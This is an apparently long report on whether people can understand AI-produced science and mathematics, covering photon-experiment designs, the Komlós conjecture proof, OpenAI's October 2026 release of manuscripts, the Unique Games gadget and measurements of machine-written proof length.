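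A layout shows where each component goes but not what it is for, so the researchers had to work that out themselves. In 50 of the 51 layouts, one photon's path runs from its crystal to a detector without mixing with any other path. The experiment needs each crystal to emit one pair of photons, but sometimes one crystal emits both pairs and the other emits none. If the crystal on the unmixed path emits none, no photon reaches that path's detector. If it emits both pairs, two photons reach that detector, leaving only two for the other three. Either way, the four detectors can't all fire, so the experimenters know to discard the attempt.

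Another surprise was that some layouts use a beam splitter just to throw away half the light. The researchers had not given Melvin any filters, so it used beam splitters instead.

### From a layout to a general idea

Understanding a design usually takes weeks, according to *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026), an essay by Krenn and the philosopher Heather Champion. The best-known success came in 2017, about two years after Melvin's first results, when physicists studying one of its designs found a new way to entangle photons. The method lines up the paths of photons from different crystals so exactly that nothing reveals which crystal a photon came from. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Quantum Technologies* (2022) lists this among the ideas that people have understood and generalised from Melvin's solutions.

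Krenn wanted such successes to depend less on luck, and adopted the philosopher Henk de Regt's definition of understanding. By this definition, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. In 2021 Krenn and his collaborators introduced Theseus, a program that represents an experiment as a graph and removes every part it can.

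In a simple graph of this kind, each dot is a detector, and each line is a crystal that sends one photon to each of the two dots it joins. A line's colour represents the photons' measured value. Suppose four detectors, A to D, have red lines joining A to B and C to D, and blue lines joining A to C and B to D. All four detectors fire together only if the lines whose crystals emit photons cover every dot exactly once. The two red lines do this, and so do the two blue ones, but no mixture does. The four photons are therefore in a combination of "all red" and "all blue", which is the two-valued version of Krenn's target state. Green lines from A to D and from B to C add a third value. A physicist can see this from the drawing without calculating a quantum state.

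Krenn and Champion report that people can usually understand Theseus's solutions immediately. In one case, the researchers recognised why a design for two-valued photons worked and extended it to photons with more values. That meets this report's standard for understanding. People had needed weeks to understand the earlier program's solutions, which suggests that the form of those solutions was a large part of the difficulty, although Krenn and Champion do not report comparing the two programs on the same problems.

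### Detectors that physicists cannot explain

Gravitational-wave detectors measure tiny distortions of space caused by events such as the collision of two black holes. Hundreds of researchers have spent two or three decades designing them. Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a computer to search for better designs. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023) presents 50 that should be more sensitive, in a public collection called the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo. The researchers are optimistic about understanding the designs, and say that pruning and readable representations helped them identify how the designs work.

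Krenn and Champion are less optimistic, writing that after half a year of analysis the team could calculate what the designs would do but could not explain the overall idea that made them work. The two accounts are compatible if the physicists recognised familiar effects in parts of a detector without seeing why the combination was so effective. Someone could still build and use one of these detectors without that explanation, much as doctors prescribe metformin without fully understanding how it works.

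### Whether every solution contains a lesson

According to Krenn and Champion, whenever a machine solves a problem that people cannot, its solution "must contain new ideas and tricks that humans can learn from".

But people can fail to solve a problem simply because there are too many possibilities to try. Melvin's random search could find a layout that solves one such problem but is no help with others. The beam splitters used in place of filters show that an unfamiliar technique need not involve a new idea. The unmixed path is a more promising sign, because it appeared in 50 of 51 solutions to different problems. A pattern that recurs so often probably has a general explanation, and the researchers found one.

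A solution might also contain an idea that people cannot learn. Krenn and Champion accept that a machine with more memory and speed could develop scientific models beyond human abilities. They expect more cases like the detectors and propose building AI teachers to deal with such cases. Alternatively, there may be no overall idea to find, because a detector's advantage could come from many small adjustments that work only in combination, like the possible small corrections in Schwartz's top-quark network.

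The claim is therefore a good reason to study a machine's solution, but it doesn't guarantee that the effort will succeed. Krenn and Champion describe designs that taught them something and designs that have not. They don't count either kind, so their experience doesn't show how often a solution contains a lesson.

### The Komlós conjecture

The Komlós conjecture is about dividing things evenly. Quanta Magazine's *‘Huge Breakthrough’ in the Math of Imbalance* (2026) illustrates it with trivia teams. Suppose three people have these scores for history and music: Ann (1, 0), Ben (0.6, 0.8) and Cara (0.8, 0.6). Each person's scores form a vector of length 1. Subtracting one team's total vector from the other's gives a difference in each subject. The imbalance is the larger difference, ignoring minus signs.

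| Teams | History | Music | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Ann and Ben against Cara | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ann and Cara against Ben | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Ann against Ben and Cara | −0.4 | −1.4 | 1.4 |

The best division has an imbalance of 0.8. With 100 people there would be 2<sup>99</sup> divisions to check, and most of them could be very uneven. In the early 1980s János Komlós conjectured that at least one is always good. In symbols, there is a constant *C* such that for any vectors **v**₁, …, **v**ₙ of length at most 1, we can choose each sign so that every coordinate of

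±**v**₁ ± **v**₂ ± … ± **v**ₙ

lies between −*C* and *C*. The same *C* must work for any number of people and any number of subjects.

In August 2026, Quanta Magazine reported that the best proven limit still grew with the number of vectors, but only as the fourth root of that number's logarithm. Nikhil Bansal and Haotian Jiang had announced this result the previous autumn, the first major advance in nearly 30 years. Bansal thought that going further would "definitely require something very new".

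### Thirty days of simplification

Guo, Fang and Lu (2026) published the proof the following month in *Vector Balancing via Directional Total Variation*. They showed that *C* can be 3√(2π), or about 7.52, and credited the proof to a system called the Odin Automatic AI Research Agent. The proof uses advanced geometry, including Cheeger constants, which compare a shape's surface area with its volume. It also uses a way of transforming shapes that Wojciech Banaszczyk introduced in 1998 and ideas that Smirnov and Vershynin published in May 2026.

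The mathematician Lawrence Hollom describes the next thirty days in *Proving the Komlós Conjecture Slowly* (Hollom, 2026). Mathematicians found that they could avoid many of the advanced techniques if they accepted a larger constant. Afonso Bandeira published a simplified version on his group's blog on 21 September. *An elementary proof of the Komlós conjecture* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) went further, using only basic probability, combinatorics and calculus. *Tighter bounds on Komlós discrepancy* (Akbas and Sra, 2026) simplified the original approach and improved its constant. Hollom then wrote an introduction that goes through the elementary proof three times in increasing detail.

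| Proof | Value of *C* | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 7.52 | Advanced geometry and analysis |
| Akbas and Sra | 6.90 | Simplified version of the first proof |
| Bandeira | 28.3 | Simplified version of the first proof |
| Karingula and Lovett | 36 | Elementary |
| Hollom | 31.2 | Elementary, based on Karingula and Lovett |

### Lifting and collapsing

We can picture the elementary proof as rearranging sand in a box centred on zero. The sand is first spread so that its balance point is at the centre. Karingula and Lovett show how to move the sand within the box until its balance point is at one of the sums ±**v**₁ ± … ± **v**ₙ. Because all the sand stays in the box, its balance point does too, so none of that sum's coordinates is large.

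Each vector **v** requires two operations. In the first, the lift, half the sand at every place moves by 3**v** and the other half by −3**v**, even if some of it temporarily leaves the box. Many places receive sand from both directions. At each place, the larger of the two amounts goes on a lower level and the smaller on an upper level. Every place with sand on the upper level can therefore be reached from two places in the original heap.

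In the second operation, the collapse, all the sand returns to places in the original heap. Sand on the lower level may have only one place to go, but sand on the upper level can always go to either of two. If the upper level holds a third of the sand, the other two thirds can shift the balance point by at most 3 × 2/3 = 2 lengths of **v**, and the upper third can shift it by up to 3 × 1/3 = 1 length in either direction. If the lower sand shifts the balance point by 2**v**, the upper sand can bring it back to **v**, and if the lower sand shifts it by 0.3**v**, the upper sand can add 0.7**v**. The total shift can always be exactly **v** or −**v**, and this decides the vector's sign.

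Hollom explains that lifting and collapsing for one vector at a time would not work, because a collapse can leave the sand so uneven that the next lift would put too little on the upper level. The proof therefore does all the lifts first, recording the level for each vector separately, and then does all the collapses. Lifting does not make the sand more uneven, and each collapse leaves the records for the other vectors unchanged, so every vector still has its third of the sand when the proof reaches its collapse.

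The constant 36 comes from the shape of the heap. For the upper level to hold a third of the sand, the heap must overlap its original position by at least two thirds after sliding by 6**v**. Karingula and Lovett use a smooth heap in a box that extends from −6 to 6 in every direction. Sliding this heap by a vector of length 1 leaves an overlap of at least 71% in any number of dimensions, so they shrink every vector to a sixth of its length. The sum of the shrunken vectors fits in the box, so the coordinates of the full-sized sum are at most 6 × 6 = 36.

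The machine's proof already contained a version of this idea. Guo and colleagues added a dimension and rearranged a smooth distribution along it. Karingula and Lovett reduced that dimension to two levels and the rearrangement to sorting two numbers. Their version is somewhat less precise, but it keeps an important part of the argument and is much easier to follow.

### The algorithm and its main idea

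These proofs show that a good division exists but not how to find one quickly. Guo and colleagues used their AI system again and obtained an efficient algorithm. Akbas and Sra put its running time at roughly *n*<sup>10</sup> steps for *n* vectors in about as many dimensions, and reduced this to about *n*<sup>4</sup> within the month. For 100 vectors, that reduces the number of steps from about 10<sup>20</sup> to about 100 million.

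Bansal (2026), in *On the Guo-Fang-Lu Algorithm for Komlós Discrepancy*, identified the new idea that makes the algorithm work. Like earlier methods, the algorithm assigns people to two teams gradually, starting with everyone halfway between them. A subject becomes dangerous when its imbalance approaches the limit while many people are still undecided. Earlier methods could not always limit the number of dangerous subjects as fewer undecided people remained. The new algorithm combines all the subjects into a single number, giving more weight to those in more danger, and never lets that number rise above 1. In the version that Bansal analyses, this ensures that there is at most one dangerous subject for every eight undecided people, so the algorithm can keep moving people without making any dangerous subject worse.

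This is good evidence that people can absorb a concept from a machine's output. In August, a leading expert said the problem needed something very new. By the end of September, he could name and explain the key idea in an AI-produced algorithm and simplify the argument around it.

### How much of the work AI did

AI also helped with the simplification. Karingula and Lovett used OpenAI's ChatGPT-6 Astra to refine their proof repeatedly, focusing on simplicity. Bansal used Astra to understand the algorithm paper and to help with calculations, but wrote the explanation himself. Hollom used several AI tools to understand and break down the proofs, and wrote his text only once he understood them fully. Nobody knows how long the same work would have taken without AI.

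The evidence that people understand the result is stronger than the evidence that they can build on it unaided. *The Komlós Problem in Matrix-Multiplication Time* (2026) presented another fast algorithm in October, and OpenAI's internal model had already used the technique from the first proof to settle a related problem. AI helped with many of the extensions, so they do not show what people could do with the idea without AI. A reading group at the Simons Institute, a research centre for theoretical computer science, prompted Bansal's note, but it is too early to tell whether the proof will become a standard part of teaching.

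### Why the proof was easier to understand

Mathematicians had several advantages over the physicists who studied the detectors. The proof stated every step, so a reader could check where each assumption was needed and look for a simpler replacement. By accepting a worse constant, Karingula and Lovett could see exactly which machinery they no longer needed. A computer could also check the result, and after their paper appeared, a researcher named Dahia wrote their proof in Lean. Physicists can also verify a detector design by calculation, and can remove a component to see what changes, but they can't separate the main idea from the details by calculating the design's sensitivity.

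The machine's proof was also less foreign than it might have been. It combined Banaszczyk's transformation, which specialists already knew, with recent work by Smirnov and Vershynin, which they could read. Lovett and Bansal had worked together on an algorithm for vector balancing years before and, like the chess grandmasters, already knew many related concepts. The case is therefore weaker evidence about whether people can understand a concept that is remote from anything they know.

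Better tools may also explain part of the difference. Krenn's team studied Melvin's first designs long before models like Astra existed, and Theseus shows that a program built to simplify can make machine designs much easier to understand. A useful test would be to ask a current model to explain one of the unexplained detectors, then see whether physicists could predict how changes to the detector would affect its sensitivity.

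Progress was so fast that Hollom joked the exact value of *C* would probably remain unknown "for at least several more weeks". But Komlós's question had been famous for four decades, and leading researchers were ready to drop other work to study the answer. Their thirty days are a poor guide to what happens when results arrive by the hundred. *Turing Agent* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI released an initial 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results.

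## The October 2026 release of AI-written mathematics

The Komlós proof was a single argument, so several teams of specialists could work on it at once. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 17 branches of mathematics. This release is therefore the best evidence so far on the test of pace, which is whether people can learn new concepts as fast as machines produce them.

### The manuscripts and the proofs

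OpenAI had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI sorted the resulting manuscripts into 372 families, each about one problem or a few related ones. The table shows four of the results the model proved in Lean.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many colours does it take to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always differ? | At least six |
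| How many steps does it take to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices? | Roughly *n*<sup>9/4</sup> are enough |
| How closely can fractions approximate π? | For any exponent *s* above 2, only finitely many fractions *p*/*q* come within 1/*q*<sup>*s*</sup> of it |
| Can a computer with very little memory solve more problems if it is allowed to toss coins? | No |

Sources differ on how many of the manuscripts had Lean proofs. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) gives 162 papers. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 9 October that about 42% of the papers had them and that the share was rising; 42% would be some 300 papers. The two figures would roughly agree if the 162 are families rather than individual papers, since 162 is 44% of the 372 families.

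The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The Chinese outlet Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that OpenAI also repaired 14 other manuscripts that day. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that by 20 November, AI companies had retracted several results without Lean proofs but none with them.

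A Lean proof guarantees only the statement as written in Lean. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, told Quanta that some of the formal statements seemed to be weaker than the ones in the manuscripts or to cover only part of them, though he had not confirmed this himself.

Specialists found even the sound manuscripts hard to read. Chaim Goodman-Strauss, an expert on tilings, saw new ideas in a paper about a three-dimensional tile but called the paper unnecessarily difficult. Mihalis Dafermos, who studies the mathematics of black holes, could not point to a specific error in several papers in his field because they were too vague to check. Daniel Litt suggested treating the manuscripts as raw data, and OpenAI later described them in much the same way.

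### The Unique Games Conjecture

One of the Lean-checked proofs settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002 while he was a doctoral student. A unique game is a puzzle with many variables. Each variable takes one of *k* values, and each rule links two variables so that any value of one allows exactly one value of the other. Suppose that A, B and C can each be 0, 1 or 2, counting round so that 2 + 1 is 0, and that there are three rules:

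- B = A + 1
- C = B + 1
- C = A + 1

If A is 0, the first two rules make B equal 1 and C equal 2, but the third requires C to be 1. Starting with A as 1 or 2 fails in the same way, so the best anyone can do is satisfy two of the three rules.

We can easily check whether a unique game has a perfect solution. We choose a value for one variable, use the rules to work out the others, and see whether they conflict. If they do, we try another of the only *k* possible starting values. But this method fails if even 1% of the rules have to be broken, because we don't know which ones, and following a single wrong rule can give wrong values to all the variables after it.

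Khot conjectured that this difficulty is unavoidable. He proposed that for any small ε, if *k* is large enough, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies at least 1 − ε of the rules from games in which no assignment satisfies more than ε. ("NP-hard" means that an efficient method would also solve a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution.) With ε at 1%, no efficient algorithm would be able to reliably tell games that are at least 99% solvable from games that are at most 1% solvable.

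The conjecture mattered because computer scientists had already worked out many of its consequences. For example, one algorithm divides a network into two groups so that the number of links between them is at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage.

### The latent alphabet gadget

Computer scientists usually prove that a puzzle is hard by translating a problem already known to be hard into it. They replace each part of the original problem with a gadget, a standard block of variables and rules. The gadget must be complete, meaning that a solution to the original problem gives a way to satisfy nearly all the rules. It must also be sound, meaning that if the original problem has no solution, no assignment of values to the variables satisfies more than a few of the rules.

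Earlier researchers built gadgets from linear functions. A linear function on strings of bits adds up certain bits and outputs whether the total is odd or even. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) describes one of these gadgets, the Grassmann gadget. The solver assigns a linear function to each small subspace of a large space of bit strings, and passes a check when the functions on overlapping subspaces agree where they overlap. Ideally, a solver could pass many checks only by using the same linear function everywhere. But a solver can cheat by scattering points through the space, giving each point its own function, and using that function on subspaces containing the point. Subspaces that share one of these points then agree, although no single function fits more than a few of the subspaces. Earlier proofs needed extra machinery to handle this kind of cheating.

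The AI proof introduces what Xie calls a latent alphabet gadget (*What the Machine Invented*, 2026). The gadget represents each value by many codes from a much larger set, the latent alphabet. An honest solver recovers the value from a code with a nonlinear rule, the decoder. The puzzle adds random noise to the codes, which rarely changes the decoder's answer but disrupts linear functions.

A simpler example shows how noise can do both. A random string of 1,001 bits can be decoded by majority, so that it stands for 1 if most of its bits are 1 and for 0 otherwise. If each bit is then flipped with a probability of 1%, about ten bits will flip, but the majority will change only about 6% of the time because the vote is seldom close. A solver might instead use the linear function that adds all the bits modulo 2. Its answer changes whenever an odd number of bits flip, which happens about half the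 time. A rule requiring the same answer before and after the noise would therefore accept the majority decoder about 94% of the time and the linear function only about 50% of the time.

The decoder must also keep every rule unique. Flipping all 1,001 bits always reverses the majority, so a fixed change to the code produces a fixed change in the value. A rule can then require one value to differ from another by a set amount, as in B = A + 1.

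The example has a loophole, since a linear function that reads only one bit would be unaffected by the noise 99% of the time. The real gadget has many more possible values, and its noise disrupts every family of linear functions that can distinguish enough of those values. The proof can then use an existing theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra unchanged.

### The first readers

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent much of her career working towards a proof of the conjecture, looked at the manuscript on the night of the release. Aaronson, her husband, published her messages the next day. She compared the manuscript to the work of someone on psychedelics and thought it was impossible to read without AI help. It cited earlier results without explaining why they applied, despite known impossibility results. When she asked the model Astra what the gadget was supposed to guarantee,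 Astra had to combine claims from all over the paper.

Moshkovitz also found the construction strange. The proof used neither of the codes she would have expected, and she called the code it did use "some alien craziness". She still thought there might be a proof based on a different code that she considered natural, but said people had a lot to learn from the aliens.

Some of this reaction was due to bad writing, which could be fixed quickly. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, reports that by 18 October his co-blogger, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, had asked Claude for a clearer version of the proof and received one. Xie's survey, dated the same month, describes the gadget in one sentence. The new concept can therefore be stated briefly, at least in outline, even though it was hard to find in the original manuscript.

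Specialists also began using the result almost immediately. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (October 2026) cites it as the Unique Games theorem. But anyone can rely on a theorem that Lean has checked without knowing how the proof works, so the citation is no evidence that the paper's authors understand the gadget. There is no sign yet of a human simplification like the elementary proof of the Komlós conjecture.

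### Two proofs about the Riemann hypothesis

The same release included a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which human experts worked through in less than two weeks in October. The full hypothesis places certain zeros of a function exactly on a line, and the October result showed that they lie within 3/8 of it. In early December, about two weeks after the proof of the full hypothesis appeared, mathematicians still had only an outline of it. Aaronson expects they will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

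The form of the proofs probably explains some of this difference. The October proof was a manuscript, and Xie traces part of its argument to a theory that Kubota and Patterson developed in 1977, so specialists had a familiar place to start. For the November proof, they had only the Lean code. But the full hypothesis is a much stronger statement, and its proof may contain more difficult ideas. A readable account of the November proof would help separate these explanations, because mathematicians could see how much difficulty remained.

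### How foreign the new ideas are

Xie's survey is the best evidence on whether the rest of the release is as alien as Moshkovitz found the gadget. It covers 38 of the 372 families, chosen because their problems are prominent. An AI system read each argument, picked out devices that might be new (usually no more than three), such as a lemma or a construction, and compared them with earlier work.

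Xie gives no overall totals, because many verdicts are mixed. In the survey's tables, 11 families have the plain label "new", nine are combinations of known ingredients and one is incremental. The other 17 have qualified labels such as "combination leaning new".

Many proofs use an old method in a new setting. One concerns Thompson's group *F*, a collection of ways to stretch and squeeze a line segment. Mathematicians had long wondered whether *F* is amenable, which roughly means that it has finite subsets that barely change when the same basic operation is applied to every member. The AI system proved that it is not, and the proof has been checked in Lean. It relies on a 1983 theorem by Benyamini and Sternfeld, who found a well-behaved way to move the points of an infinite-dimensional ball within the ball so that every point shifts by at least a fixed distance. The proof assigns a point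 of the ball to each member of a finite subset of *F*, and shows that if *F* were amenable, some point would hardly move.

The survey found no new foundational theory comparable to perfectoid spaces. The new concepts are devices inside proofs, and specialists can study them one at a time using theories they already know. Most seem to belong to the first kind that Pierucci and colleagues describe, which people were unlikely to think of but can follow once they see them. Much human mathematics also progresses this way, and Gasarch jokingly implies that most mathematicians, like AI, combine known ideas and write them up badly.

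At least one device has already proved useful elsewhere. An AI proof about circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations, contained a lemma for rewriting a formula as a weighted sum of simpler ones after some inputs have been fixed at random. The original manuscript used it to show that certain circuits with three layers must be very large. Xie reports extending the result to circuits with any fixed number of layers *D* ≥ 3, which need at least

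2<sup>Ω((*n* log *n* / log log *n*)<sup>1/(*D*−1)</sup>)</sup>

operations for inputs of length *n*. (Here Ω hides a constant that depends on *D*.) This meets part of the standard for understanding, which requires people to be able to extend a concept.

The survey may still make the release look more familiar than it is. An AI reader that describes each device in existing vocabulary could miss whatever that vocabulary doesn't cover, as automatic labels for a language model's features can. Looking for up to three devices per family is also a poor way to find a new theory spread across many manuscripts. And OpenAI released solutions to fewer than one in ten of the problems it had tried. The model may have solved the ones closest to existing methods, in which case later solutions could be less familiar.

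### Attention as the scarce resource

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton argue that the manuscripts have little value until people understand them. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because many people have read, doubted, simplified, taught and used it. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) points out that machine-written proofs make this a problem of quantity, because the supply of certified results no longer depends on how many people are willing to produce them.

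DeMillo and Lipton say that producing another manuscript now takes almost no effort but reading one takes as much as ever, so a flood of manuscripts will use up the attention needed to find the good ones. They compare an unreadable verified proof to a single bit of information, because mathematicians learn from it only that the theorem is true. They accept that a machine's output may contain a valuable lemma, but say somebody still has to extract it, criticise it and connect it with what people know. They challenge AI companies to choose one important theorem and send someone to explain it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society.

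Aaronson is more hopeful. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 families could use them to do many new things, some of practical value. His prediction depends on people understanding the ideas first, so it is compatible with much of DeMillo and Lipton's argument.

The evidence so far supports Aaronson on the value of the ideas. Few physicists could have learned much from Heisenberg's first paper, but it became useful after Born and Jordan rewrote it. This counts against DeMillo and Lipton's claim that a manuscript is effectively useless if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it. Xie's lemma and the Komlós proof show that people can also extract ideas from machine-written mathematics. If Aaronson is right, the separate problem of scarce attention gets worse, because more of the manuscripts are worth reading.

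*A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) asks in what sense mathematicians know a theorem if none of them has read its proof. By the measures of absorption used here, they can use the theorem but have not absorbed the concepts in its proof.

### How long the backlog would take

Suppose that understanding one family takes an expert five months. This seems a reasonable order of magnitude, since at least seven people published simplifications or explanations of the Komlós proof within about thirty days of its appearance. Understanding all 372 families would then take 1,860 expert-months, or 155 expert-years. If 1,000 experts could each work on any problem, they would finish in under two months.

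But each expert can work on only some of the problems. Suppose 980 of them can cover 332 of the families, and only the other 20 can understand the remaining 40. The first group finishes in 332 × 5 / 980 ≈ 1.7 months, while the second needs 40 × 5 / 20 = 10 months. The larger group can't help the smaller one without first learning its subject.

Unique games are one such specialised subject. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) and Huxiu report that Dor Minzer of MIT had spent seven years on related problems when, on 11 September, he heard rumours of an AI proof. Three days later, he and two doctoral students posted a 95-page proof of a weaker result before they had finished polishing it. Few people are as well prepared to study the new gadget, and the release's many other results in complexity theory would also take up their time.

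Experts may also be unwilling to do the work, or unable to afford it. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of more than 800 mathematicians including Peter Scholze, called for a boycott of OpenAI. The company has promised $5 million to help mathematicians examine and build on AI results. Spread over 155 expert-years, that is about $32,000 per expert-year, much less than a professor's salary.

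The estimate also assumes that nothing new arrives in the meantime. The table shows how many experts would have to work full-time to keep up with repeated releases of the same size, even if they could all work on any problem.

| Time between releases | Experts needed |
|---|---|
| One year | 155 |
| Six months | 310 |
| Two months | 930 |
| One month | 1,860 |

With only 1,000 experts and a release every month, the backlog would grow by 860 expert-months, or 172 families, each month.

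Fewer results followed in October and November, but they included some of the most famous problems in the field. On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three more, in mathematics, computer science and physics. By 8 November, open problems were being solved so fast that Aaronson could not write about each one, as he explained in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came on 20 November. Three days later, according to Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a simpler relative of the P versus NP problem. On 25 November, he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that the Riemann proof already felt like last week's news.

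New results can also change which old ones are worth studying. In October, OpenAI's model showed that roughly *n*<sup>9/4</sup> steps are enough to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices. Seven weeks later, it proved that the exponent cannot be lowered. People who had studied the first proof hoping to lower the exponent could no longer use what they had learned for that purpose.

In the lecture *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Williamson (2026) describes mathematics as a conversation over millennia, with long silences while people digest what others have said. When he began preparing the lecture in May, he expected to need several slides to persuade mathematicians that language models could sometimes be useful in research.

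AI could shorten the work of understanding too, as it did for Moshkovitz and Fortnow. If it cut five expert-months of work to one, the October backlog would fall from 155 expert-years to 31. OpenAI is also trying to organise the work better. For its later release, it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for groups studying the results. But better models are likely to produce new results faster, and nobody has measured whether they speed up human understanding by as much.

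## How long and how reusable machine-written proofs are

How long people need to understand a machine-written proof depends partly on how much of it is essential. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines of Lean when he released it. If the argument needs that many, nobody will read it all. But if most of the lines repeat one another or contribute nothing to the result, an editor can cut them and leave a proof that mathematicians can study. Several groups have measured machine-written proofs, and their results are the most direct evidence so far on the test of statement.

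### Naming things to make proofs shorter

Some proofs may have no short form. *Compression Is All You Need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) uses "formal mathematics" to mean everything that follows from the axioms by valid steps. It argues that human mathematics is the tiny part of this that people can compress by naming things and using those names to define further things.

Their example is how we write numbers. With only the symbol 1, writing 365 takes 365 ones. If we name ten ones "10" and ten tens "100", we can write it as three hundreds, six tens and five ones, which is 14 symbols. Each further name multiplies the range by ten and adds at most nine symbols.

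| Names defined | Largest number before the next name | Symbols it takes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 99 | 18 |
| 10 and 100 | 999 | 27 |
| 10, 100 and so on up to 100,000 | 999,999 | 54 |

The definitions themselves never get longer, because each new name stands for ten copies of the one before.

Names help much less with strings whose letters can come in any order. There are 2<sup>20</sup>, or about 1.05 million, strings of 20 letters that use only *a* and *b*. If we name any ten patterns, we have 12 symbols in all. Five or fewer of these symbols can spell at most 12 + 12² + 12³ + 12⁴ + 12⁵ = 271,452 strings, so nearly three quarters of the 20-letter strings need more than five symbols, whichever patterns we chose. Aksenov and colleagues prove more generally that unless the number of names grows exponentially with their length, some strings will always shrink by no more than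 a constant factor.

The study examined about 464,000 entries in Mathlib to see which case human mathematics resembles. It counted the words and symbols in each entry, then calculated how long the entry would be if every name were replaced by its definition until only basic terms remained. Entries built on chains of about 300 definitions were roughly as long as entries near the bottom, typically 50 to 120 words and symbols, but the expanded length about doubled with each layer. One theorem in algebraic geometry would expand to around 10<sup>104</sup> terms, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

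Mathlib therefore behaves like the numbers, not the strings, partly because its contributors deliberately break up long definitions. The data thus show how people choose to write mathematics, and are only indirect evidence of what they could follow.

Some proofs cannot be shortened by naming new concepts. An example is a proof that a puzzle with 100 yes-or-no variables has no solution, meaning that no combination of answers satisfies all its conditions. Computer scientists believe that for typical puzzles of this kind, any such proof is exponentially long, because no method works much better than going through the 2<sup>100</sup> combinations. A machine could prove a smaller case and Lean would accept the proof, but no editor could reduce it to an idea.

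In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026), Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman argue that AI systems, like people, will have to stay in the compressible part of mathematics, because even a system a billion times faster than people could not handle a proof of 10<sup>100</sup> steps. This is a good argument against proofs of that length. But Claude managed 17 million lines, so there is still a wide range of proof lengths that a machine can handle and a person cannot.

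### Comparing machine and human proofs

The largest reported difference comes from a December 2026 preprint on "compression debt", which is high when an author writes a proof out in full instead of dividing it into named lemmas that later work can use. According to Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), an AI-written summary, the preprint compared 192 main theorems by OpenAI's agents with the main theorems of 51 human-led projects. For statements of similar length, the agents' proofs were about 20 times as long and had far more compression debt.

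People and agents were both less likely to build on a theorem with a lot of debt. Among theorems of similar length, the ones agents built on had the same amount of debt as the ones people built on. The agents therefore chose what to reuse much as people did, although the agents' own proofs were harder to reuse.

In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) compared whole libraries instead of main theorems. They measured Mathlib, two other libraries in which people review every contribution, and four that AI systems wrote with little or no such review. They counted inline claims, which are facts proved inside a longer proof, where no other proof can use them. They also counted theorems and other declarations, such as definitions, that are marked private so that no other file can use them. The last column of the table covers the one-off proofs that Mathlib's contributors keep outside the main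 library.

| Measure | Human-written libraries | AI-written libraries | Mathlib's one-off proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline claims per theorem | 0.21–0.64 | 0.81–3.22 | 0.89 |
| Theorems with at least one inline claim | 10–21% | 25–49% | 31% |
| Private declarations | 1–4% | 14–37% | 3% |

The one-off proofs have about as many inline claims as the AI-written libraries that use fewer of them. People evidently write this way too when they only want to prove a particular theorem, so a proof's purpose may explain part of the difference. It does not explain the difference in private declarations, which are rare in all the human work.

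The median proof in the AI-written libraries was 22 to 49 words and symbols long, compared with 10 to 17 in the human-written ones. That difference is much smaller than the factor of 20 in the compression-debt study, but that study covered main results, and the median theorem in a library is a minor lemma. The two studies also seem to disagree about reuse. Asher and Pellegrino found that used theorems had more inline claims than unused ones, averaging 0.28 and 0.09 in Mathlib. Many unused theorems are probably simple consequences with very short proofs, so a comparison that ignores length can give the opposite result from one that accounts for it.

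The third comparison is of proofs in ordinary language. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three language models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. Each proof could cite only Euclid's definitions, his basic assumptions and earlier propositions. The models' average proof lengths ranged from 375 to 702 words, compared with 314 in a standard English translation of Euclid. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, versus 13% in the human proofs.

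Some of this difference is only in how the proofs cite results. For the model that Li and colleagues tested most, 68% of the proofs followed Euclid's reasoning but cited it at a different level of detail, for example by naming an assumption that Euclid left unstated. Roughly half of the extra citations were to results that Euclid's proof used only indirectly, since the models often cited the results behind a theorem where Euclid cited the theorem itself. This makes a proof longer but no less familiar, because a reader who knows the theorem can substitute it for those results.

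### Whether the extra length is redundant

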